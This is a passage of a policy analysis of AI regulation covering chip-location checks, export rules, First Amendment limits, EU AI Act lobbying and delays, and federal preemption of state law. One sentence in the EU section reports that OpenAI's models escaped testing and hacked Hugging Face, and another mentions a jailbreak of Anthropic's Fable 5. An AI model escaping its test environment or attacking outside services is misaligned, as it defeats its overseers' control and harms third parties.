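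| Exempt companies that run a good programme against abuse | No routine identity check | Any case that the company's own programme misses |

The anonymous report is the most promising option for AI training. Under the existing statute, officials need some reason to investigate before they can ask for records, and they have none if they don't know about a large training run. A report that doesn't name the customer would alert them. Congress might still have to authorise such reports, because even an anonymous one could count as information about a customer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) supported the exemption in the last row, which the department had proposed, but wanted due process before officials could revoke it.

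Commerce appears never to have made the proposal final. President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reports when he returned to office in January 2025, although the identity checks rested on an older order. In November 2026 the department used export controls to address foreign training runs instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre has to find out where its large customers' parent companies are based, but it has no reason to check a blogger's identity. The rule took effect on November 19, and the department is accepting comments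 until January 19, 2027.

Ordinary users of AI models could still face nationality checks. After the June 2026 order barring foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers adopt such controls, Americans could be asked for passports to use a chatbot.

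### Locating AI chips

The Chip Security Act would track hardware, which is much less intrusive than tracking customers. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable checks, including audits at the buyer's site, certificates from an American company that still controls the chips, and "ping-based location verification".

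In a ping check, a server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100 × t kilometres away.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in China. A slow network can only make a chip look further away than it is. The check can still fail if a smuggler copies the secret key that identifies the chip and answers from another machine.

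*The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund's defense of the bill, says the bill doesn't enable surveillance. There are good grounds for this claim, because a ping check needs only the chip's identity and the timing of its reply. A site audit could reveal more, because inspectors enter the building and may see who uses the machines.

Nvidia objects that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill explicitly forbids such things, but the clause it quotes is weaker than that. It only prevents anyone from reading the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch. It doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding one or officials from demanding one under another law. An outright prohibition could close that gap, but the government would then be unable to disable a smuggled chip remotely.

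The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on December 1 that Nvidia would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. That requirement makes it harder to argue that every form of checking is infeasible.

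The bill's protection may be weaker than its supporters hope. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, points out that the March 2026 text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random. A smuggler who knows the date of an audit can return the chips before it. Surprise inspections would catch more smuggling, but they would disrupt honest data centres more. Pings are less intrusive and more frequent than inspections, so the option that protects privacy best may also detect the most smuggling. Officials could delete the ping records after, say, 90 days, but that would make smuggling routes harder to reconstruct.

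The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In early December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach the bill and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not released the final text by December 4.

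### Publishing code and weights

Restricting the release of model weights may limit speech that the First Amendment protects. This argument comes from the 1990s, when American export rules required a licence to publish encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley.

In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for Bernstein. It held that programmers express ideas in source code, the form of a program that people read and write. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech before it happens, and the court found that it lacked firm deadlines and adequate court review. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The opinion in *Bernstein*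 is therefore not binding precedent, though people often cite it as if it settled the matter.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed with Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that courts must consider what the code does when someone runs it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech but found that the order targeted its ability to unlock DVDs. Under the test both courts applied, a restriction can survive if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't burden substantially more speech than it needs to.

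Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is, because people don't write them by hand and no one can learn an author's views by reading a trillion numbers. But scientists publish weights so that others can check and extend their work, and those readers learn much less from a paper without them. A court might well find that weights deserve some protection and then consider the purpose of the restriction. A ban on releasing models that build working cyberattacks concerns what a model does, while a ban on models that generate disinformation, an ability on the Commerce Department's 2024 list of concerns, comes much closer to a ban on ideas.

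Few existing rules would test these arguments. The November 2026 export rule removed a January 2025 control on model weights. The Commerce Department had already said it wouldn't enforce that control, which also exempted weights that were already public.

A drafter who wants to restrict releases can reduce the legal risk with a narrow technical trigger, a quick hearing before a judge and an expiry date. A developer could make the judge's decision irrelevant by publishing the weights first, so the law would also need a temporary ban on publishing them, perhaps for ten days. Leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking in 2026, so a six-month restriction would often end at about the time someone else published an equivalent model. If no one did, attackers would get the model on a date they knew in advance.

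### Making companies report on safety

The First Amendment also limits what the government can make a company say. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California requirement that large social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that the requirement compelled companies to state opinions on controversial subjects. It applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and held that the requirement would probably fail. California later settled and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

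A more lenient rule applies when the government requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. The phrase comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising. A requirement that an AI company report the theft of its model's weights probably falls under that rule. A requirement that it publish an assessment of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe may not, because people disagree strongly about the answer.

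*NetChoice v. Bonta*, another Ninth Circuit decision from 2024, should worry drafters more. The law in that case made online companies assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful material. The court thought it probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on which content was harmful and act as censors for the state. SB 53 differs because it concerns catastrophic harm and has developers write their own safety frameworks. But it also makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and a developer that thinks such risks are imaginary could make much the same complaint.

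No court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The closest case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. The ruling is mildly encouraging for people drafting disclosure rules, but a summary of training data is more factual than an estimate of the chance of a disaster.

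The safest fix is to require only facts. A bill could make developers publish which tests they ran, the scores, and any serious incidents, and let others decide whether the results are alarming. The public would lose the judgement of the people who know the model best, and regulators would need time and expertise to interpret the scores. A bill could instead require developers to send their opinions to a regulator in confidence. This would probably draw fewer objections, but it is still compelled speech, and outside researchers could no longer catch a careless assessment.

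### Vague criteria and disfavoured companies

The director of the National Security Agency has the final say on which models fall under Executive Order 14409. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the order in June 2026 as "a step in the right direction". But he called giving the director so much discretion a "dangerous precedent", according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). Londoño thought the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. He also worried about how officials would choose the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model. A software company left off that list might have to look for flaws in its software without a tool that its competitors already have.

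He had in mind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to waive its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then kept using Anthropic's Claude models while it looked for a replacement, according to *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen, 2026). That continued use is hard to reconcile with a serious security risk, so the designation looks partly like punishment.

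Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models without publishing the directive or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department most likely used its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The known complaint about Fable 5 concerned software exploits, so outsiders couldn't tell whether that power applied. They also couldn't tell why the department had singled out Anthropic, and some suspected retaliation.

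The evidence for retaliation is weak. Amazon had reported a real way around the model's safeguards, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. The action also didn't depend on the NSA's criteria, so it doesn't show that anyone has misused them. But Londoño's objection doesn't require proof of bad motives, because when the reasons are secret, a company can't tell whether officials treated it fairly, or prove it if they didn't.

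Officials have a good reason to keep some of this secret. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A precise public definition would also go out of date quickly. Nguyen, a senior fellow for AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that a model that looks unremarkable on its own can become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software. Officials need some discretion to catch such a model.

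That secrecy goes further than the tests require. Hickok points out that the order doesn't provide for an unclassified summary to Congress or a role for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. By contrast, regulators of drugs and cars publish their criteria and keep records that a court can review.

The compromise suggested for licences, publishing the danger level but keeping the test questions secret, would also address much of Londoño's complaint. But a developer could aim just below the published level, and officials would need a separate power to deal with an ability nobody had listed. Nguyen warns that a definition can also be too broad and overwork the few people able to do the testing.

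An audit after the fact would weaken detection less. Inspectors with security clearances could compare each model's score with how officials treated that model. If ten models scored above the threshold and officials held back only the one whose developer was suing the government, the inspectors would ask why and report to Congress. The audit wouldn't slow down any decision or reveal any test question, but it wouldn't help a company until months after the harm.

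Requiring officials to give written reasons for restricting a model would help sooner. They could be required to send the developer a classified explanation within a few days of the restriction, and to publish a short summary once the developer had fixed the flaw. In an emergency they could restrict the model before writing the explanation, so the main burden would be staff time.

Expiry dates can apply to the power itself as well as to each use of it. If the NSA's authority lapsed after two years, Congress would have to look at how officials had used it before renewing it. But Congress could let the testing lapse because it was deadlocked over something else, and a company with a dangerous model might wait for that to happen. A drafter could reduce that risk by making the testing permanent and letting only the power to restrict models expire. Officials would still find out about a dangerous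 model after that power expired, although they might need help from Congress or a court to stop it.

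## National competitiveness

An official who thinks a safety rule is affordable may still oppose it because she expects another country to benefit. The usual complaint is that regulation will make the country lose its lead in AI. This combines three predictions, each of which can be true without the others: developers will move abroad, those that stay will slow down, and a less careful rival will gain.

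### Three predictions

AI companies have little to tie them to one place. A few hundred researchers can relocate, and the weights of a large model fit on a hard drive. Founders can also choose another country before they start a company, which a count of departures would miss. But most frontier laws apply wherever the product is sold. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers any provider that puts a model on the European market, regardless of where it is based (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*). A French company that moves to Texas escapes the Act only if it also gives up its European customers. Evidence that a law affects where companies operate or sell would include changes of headquarters, the locations of new labs, and products that companies withhold.

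The second prediction is most plausible for companies that are behind, which have less revenue to sustain them during a delay and fewer engineers to spare for documentation. Researchers could measure the effect using release dates and staff hours. But safety failures also slow companies down. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 19 days after one reported jailbreak, and a check that found the problem before launch might have saved most of that time. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, argues that good regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends. That is plausible for hospitals and banks, but the effect should be visible in sales, and there is little sign so far that buyers prefer European models because of the Act.

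The third prediction has the highest stakes. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of a catastrophic accident by one percentage point but raises the chance that an authoritarian rival gains a lasting military advantage by two points. Someone who considers those outcomes equally bad should oppose the rule even if it works as intended. Supporters of safety rules can reply that a country can also lose its lead through theft. A foreign agency that copies a leading model's weights gains in an afternoon what might have taken it months to develop, so a duty to secure the weights protects the lead. Judging this prediction requires knowing how large the lead is, whether the rule delays research or only releases, and how the rival would respond.

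### The 2023 fight over the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, mainly as a law about uses of AI. In June 2023, after ChatGPT's success, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models. Mistral, a two-month-old French startup, and Aleph Alpha, a German startup with money from SAP and Bosch, fought hardest against these duties. Both feared falling behind American and Chinese competitors.

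Aleph Alpha and Mistral had remarkable access to their governments. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group critical of business lobbying, counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November. Mistral had just 22 employees, but its chief lobbyist and co-founder, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. As minister, O had wanted more regulation, even if Europe's rules then differed from America's. But in 2023 he helped to organise a letter in which 150 European companies said the EU's AI Act would endanger the continent's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

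At a technical meeting on November 9, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models. Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting two hours early (Taylor Wessing, 2023). Nine days later the three governments circulated a joint paper proposing that developers follow a code of conduct and publish data sheets about their models, with sanctions only after repeated breaches (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). They argued that the risks lay in how people applied the technology. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, replied that even self-regulation would need minimum standards for transparency and cybersecurity, which the Act already provided for.

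The two sides settled in December after 36 hours of talks. All providers of general-purpose models would have basic duties, such as technical documentation. Only providers of models above a compute threshold would also have to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect against cyberattacks. Chun and colleagues cite a report that the threshold, 10^25 FLOP, was a compromise between demands for 10^24 and 10^26. Corporate Europe Observatory says that only GPT-4 met the threshold at the time, and that the deal removed most of Parliament's binding duties, including checks on fundamental rights. Mistral's chief executive called the result "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's said it was fine.

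Under Parliament's version, both startups would have paid for compliance themselves. The Future Society's highest estimate for that version was 1.34 percent of the investment in a model, or €268,000 for a €20 million model. A company of 22 people would notice that expense but could probably afford it.

The three governments' alternative would have moved the work of compliance to companies that build on models. Meyer (2023) points out in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that it would have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it. A European company that sold hiring software built on GPT-4 would have had to show that its product was safe without being able to inspect the model. So a proposal meant to support European companies could have raised costs for many more of them than it helped. Creative businesses would also have lost out, because they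 wanted developers to disclose whose work their models were trained on.

OpenAI would have had the same duties in France as Mistral, so the startups' fear of American competition was also partly misplaced. Mistral was at a disadvantage because it had less revenue to cover the fixed cost of compliance, which is a reason to exempt small companies but not every foundation model.

In February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral that included a €15 million investment. They had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Some members of the European Parliament asked whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The overlap doesn't establish that, since Mistral had plenty of its own reasons to lobby, but the deal undercut Mistral's talk of a sovereign European industry. Aleph Alpha moved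 away from competing on large language models later that year, well before the Act's duties on such models began in August 2025.

### The EU's later delays

On July 3, 2025, the heads of nearly 50 large European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked the European Commission to pause duties on general-purpose models and high-risk systems for two years, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. They warned that complex rules threatened both "European champions" and the ability of other industries to use AI at the scale needed to compete, The Sun (Malaysia) reported. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause on July 4, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

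That November the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules after all. Parliament agreed on June 16, 2026, and the member governments on June 29. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before many of those rules would have applied.

| Duty | Original date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Not delayed |
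| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | August 2026 | Delayed to December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | Delayed to August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | In force; systems already on sale had until December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented | None (added in 2026) | In force since December 2, 2026 |

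The official reason, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance harder than expected. The record supports this. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated research briefing. Competitiveness also mattered. Uuk summarises New York Times reporting that fears about it slowed the Act's implementation. But the executives had also asked for a pause for general-purpose models, where a code of practice stood in for the missing standards, and they didn't get one. That suggests the missing standards mattered more than the executives' letter.

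The makers of high-risk systems, including small companies that don't yet have a quality management system, would have paid first without the delay. The delay shifts some of the burden to job applicants and students, who may face unfair decisions from poorly tested software for another 16 months. Companies that prepared on time also lose out, because they have spent money that their competitors can put off spending.

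The amendment gives smaller companies simpler paperwork and lower penalties, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it doesn't materially reduce the work of complying with the high-risk rules. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only bought time. She is right that a delay does little for a company that will find the duties just as heavy in 2027, but people who want the Act's protection can accept a delay much more easily than a deletion.

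The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since August 2026, but the safety unit of its AI Office has only about 40 people. When OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face in July, it was unclear whether the Act applied, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. As of late September, the Commission's leaders hadn't decided whether to regulate more strictly, given the possible costs if other countries didn't follow. In November they asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

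### The American chip-export rule

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, in its last full week. The rule was meant to protect the US lead in AI, but opponents argued that it would endanger that lead.

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off. Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India, each faced a cap through 2027 equivalent to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, although buyers could get more with special approval. The administration wanted to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through third countries and to keep the largest training runs in the United States and allied countries.

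The cap allowed each country about $1.25 billion worth of chips, assuming a price of $25,000 each. Most countries in the middle group would probably never have reached it. The cost would have fallen on the few countries planning enormous data centres, on Nvidia, and on cloud companies that wanted to build there. Small cloud companies would have had more trouble than Microsoft or Google qualifying for the approvals that lifted the cap.

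Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the rule. They argued that countries unable to buy American chips would turn to other suppliers, which would then use the revenue to catch up. This is a commercial version of the third prediction, and it depends on rival suppliers having chips to export. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, China's main supplier, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If China had exported all of them, they would have equalled the combined caps of four countries. The argument was stronger over a longer period, since Huawei could expand production.

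On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Officials said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with the countries in the middle group. Because the rule never operated, nobody knows how much it would have reduced sales or smuggling.

### How much of a lead a review uses up

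In 2026 the competitiveness argument moved to government review before release. The figures below are an illustration. Suppose a country's best models are six months, or 180 days, ahead of its rival's. If a review takes R days, the developer spends T of those days on its own testing anyway, and the lead is L days, then the share of the lead that the review uses is

max(0, R − T) / L.

| Review | Internal testing at the same time | Added delay | Share of a 180-day lead |
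|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | None | 90 days | One half |
| 30 days | None | 30 days | One sixth |
| 90 days | 45 days | 45 days | One quarter |
| 30 days | 45 days | None | None |

The 90-day review matches the window reported for the draft order that the White House withdrew in May 2026, and the 30-day review matches the limit in the order that replaced it.

A 90-day review delays each model's public release by 90 days, but the lab can train the next model in the meantime. The delays accumulate only if the lab needs something from the release before it can continue, such as revenue or user feedback. The lab can also still use the model internally during the review, so the review threatens a commercial lead more than a military one. A rival that learns by distilling released models has to wait for the release too.

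A six-month lead is realistic but very uncertain. UK AISI estimated that Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking. A 90-day review that doesn't overlap with other work would use up three-quarters of a four-month lead, or about 43 percent of a seven-month lead. The gap may differ for other abilities. Labs in both countries also have unreleased models, which tests of public models can't measure.

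The gap in computing capacity looks larger. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Two sites are a poor guide to national totals, and Chinese companies rent chips abroad. If the ratio did hold for whole training runs, a Chinese lab would take about 18 months to match an American model at the sixfold yearly efficiency gain used earlier. The measured gap in hacking is well under half of that. Distillation, rented chips and published research may account for the difference, or American labs may use only a small part of their capacity to train any one model. If distillation accounts for much of it, preventing distillation would protect the American lead better than skipping a 30-day review.

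### Have developers moved or held back products?

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and there seem to be no reported cases of a frontier developer leaving the state because of it. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which suggests the company wasn't planning to leave to avoid it. This is decent evidence that a light law doesn't drive developers away when it applies wherever they are based. It doesn't show how companies would respond to licensing, and a year is too short to see where new labs will start.

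Companies have held back products from Europe, but the best-known cases happened before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began. Google delayed its Bard chatbot in the EU until July 2023, two months after most of the world got it, because Ireland's privacy regulator had raised questions. Meta said in July 2024 that it wouldn't release its next models for images and text in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its main dispute was over whether data-protection law let it train on Europeans' posts. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in most countries in December 2024, but not in the EU or Britain until February 2025. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act can't fully explain that delay.

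These cases show that European startups and consumers can lose access when the law is unclear, even if no developer relocates. A researcher could test the Act's own effect by comparing release dates in the EU and Britain for every frontier model since 2023. If the EU's dates fell further behind Britain's after August 2025, or after enforcement began a year later, the Act would be a likely cause.

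### Designing for foreign competition

Matching allies' safety requirements mainly addresses the fear that companies will move abroad. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks, including six American state bills, the EU's code of practice and the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024. All nine include a published safety framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. A law requiring the same measures would cost little for companies that already take them, and moving to an allied country wouldn't save them much. But CSIS describes the shared measures as a minimum common denominator. Most of the current laws don't require developers to withhold a model that is too dangerous, so a law that copies them exactly will probably lack that protection.

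Under **mutual recognition**, a developer files one report and several governments accept it. The EU's code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, while California usually allows 15 days for a critical incident, so one report by the fifth day could satisfy both. The EU would find it harder to accept a Californian report, because it also counts violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents, and the report might not mention them. A common form with a short supplement for each government would avoid most of the duplicate work. Governments would still have to agree on who asks the follow-up questions, or a company might send its report to whichever regulator asks the fewest.

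**Triggers tied to a rival's conduct** address the third prediction. A law might cut a 90-day review to 30 days if government testers found that a foreign model was within three months of the best domestic one. But this relaxes the checks when both countries are competing hardest, and it lets a rival weaken another country's safety law by releasing a good model. A trigger does less damage if it shortens only the waiting time and leaves the duties to secure weights and report incidents in place. A law could instead delay a duty until the rival adopts a similar one. That gives the rival some reason to act, but the duty protects nobody until then, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the rival is complying.

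**Applying the same safety rules to foreign models sold at home** stops less careful competitors from undercutting domestic companies in their own market. The EU already does this, and equal treatment is easier to defend in a trade dispute than a ban. But these rules don't help domestic companies compete abroad, and they can't stop people from downloading a Chinese open-weight model. Some foreign developers may also decide that a small market isn't worth the paperwork. Local startups that built on their models would then need a replacement, quite possibly a more expensive one from the domestic companies the rules were meant to protect.

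## Overriding state law in exchange for federal rules

Some AI companies will accept federal safety duties if Congress also preempts, or overrides, state AI laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Overriding state laws lowers the companies' costs. But people those laws protected, such as children or musicians, lose that protection and may get nothing from the federal safety rules.

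### The 2025 freeze

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The clause exempted laws that apply to everyone, such as fraud law. Charlie Bullock of the legal research institute LawAI wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the clause would have replaced the states' AI laws with "essentially nothing".

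Developers would have gained from the freeze on state AI laws, but many others expected it to hurt them. Parents' groups would have lost state rules on chatbots and deepfakes, and musicians would have lost Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from AI imitations of their voices. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop the freeze.

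Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, softened the freeze on state AI laws. In his version, only states that took money from a new $500 million infrastructure fund had to suspend their laws. On June 29 he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to shorten the freeze to five years and exempt laws protecting children and performers. But an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics feared that companies would claim every law they disliked did so. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, then moved to delete the freeze, and on July 1 the Senate did so by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Even Cruz voted for deletion, so the count overstates how many senators had opposed the freeze from the start.

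The freeze lost support in much the same way as SB 1047, although it would have removed rules rather than added them. Its sponsors faced stronger objections than Wiener did, because the freeze would have taken existing protections away from the people who objected.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override these laws since then and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can't do so by itself, and an agency can do so only where Congress has given it the power. Companies that wanted a lasting override therefore needed a statute. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so they also needed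 something to offer Democrats.

### Why developers want one national rule

A company usually trains a model once and sells it in every state. If California's law makes the company change the training, people in Ohio get the changed model too, though none of them voted for California's legislators. According to Biometric Update, the White House makes a similar argument in its framework for Congress, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate. States would keep their general laws on fraud and on protecting children and consumers. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* (Londoño, 2026), from the Cato Institute, adds that other digital technologies have taught the country how costly and confusing a patchwork of state rules can be.

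A single federal rule would save small companies the most relative to revenue, if the state laws it replaced applied to them. Suppose each additional state law costs a company $300,000 a year in legal advice and separate reports, and 20 states pass one. The total is $6 million a year, which is 0.06 percent of revenue for a lab earning $10 billion and 60 percent for a startup earning $10 million. But the frontier AI laws in California and New York mostly don't apply to startups that small.

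Those two laws also share most of their definitions, so complying with the existing patchwork of state laws costs a large lab little. Labs have more reason to worry about future state laws, because nobody knows what 20 legislatures will want in 2028. Opponents of preemption want states to remain free to pass those laws, because states have acted while Congress has not.

### The Great American AI Act

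On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft that proposed federal duties for AI developers in exchange for preemption of state law. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents, submit to audits and hire federally licensed organisations to assess their precautions. The draft also protected whistleblowers and authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which then had $15 million. The preemption would be a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

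States would keep their laws on how people use AI, and victims could still sue under ordinary product liability law. State attorneys general could request the companies' confidential reports and enforce the federal rules. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It lists only two laws as preempted, California's AB 2013 and part of its SB 942. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft itself doesn't distinguish between federalizing and preempting state laws.

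AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI challenged in court, applies to developers of any size, so startups and open-source developers have to comply along with the largest labs. Trahan's office gave this as the reason for overriding it. The draft would have helped startups and open-source developers, but a novelist who wanted to know whether a model had been trained on books like hers would have lost a source of information. SB 942 makes larger AI companies mark generated images, audio and video. The draft would have replaced that requirement with voluntary standards, which would have hurt people trying to recognise fakes.

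Bullock thought the ban would reach much further. He expected it to override Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, Colorado's law on automated decisions and some of California's privacy regulations. He was less sure about state laws on chatbots and children. A law against chatbots that encourage self-harm appears to regulate a finished product, but if a company can comply only by retraining its model, a judge may decide that the law regulates development.

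Bullock's main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. Federal law barred California from adding its own rules for slaughterhouses, so the state had banned the sale of certain meat instead. The Court struck down the sales ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses. The law firm DLA Piper reads the draft more narrowly, concluding in *US Federal* that laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots would survive because the draft exempts rules that apply after a model's release. No court has interpreted the phrase "specifically regulating" in a preemption law, so child-safety groups couldn't know which reading courts would adopt.

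More than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the ban, according to Axios (2026), and Massachusetts advocacy groups wrote to Trahan to oppose it. Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Under Bullock's reading, unions had a plausible grievance because automated decisions include hiring decisions, though the draft would have kept general labour laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry as well.

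Safety advocates were the likeliest allies of a bill about catastrophic risk, but many of them also objected. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". Her description leaves out the audits and incident reports, but it is close to the truth for a group concerned only with children, which would give up state laws in exchange for protection against bioweapons and cyberattacks.

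### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors revised the preemption clause over the next seven weeks. On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 9 of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from imposing new catastrophic-risk duties on AI developers in only three areas: public disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It explicitly exempts laws protecting minors, general laws, rules for people who use AI, and states' own purchases of AI systems.

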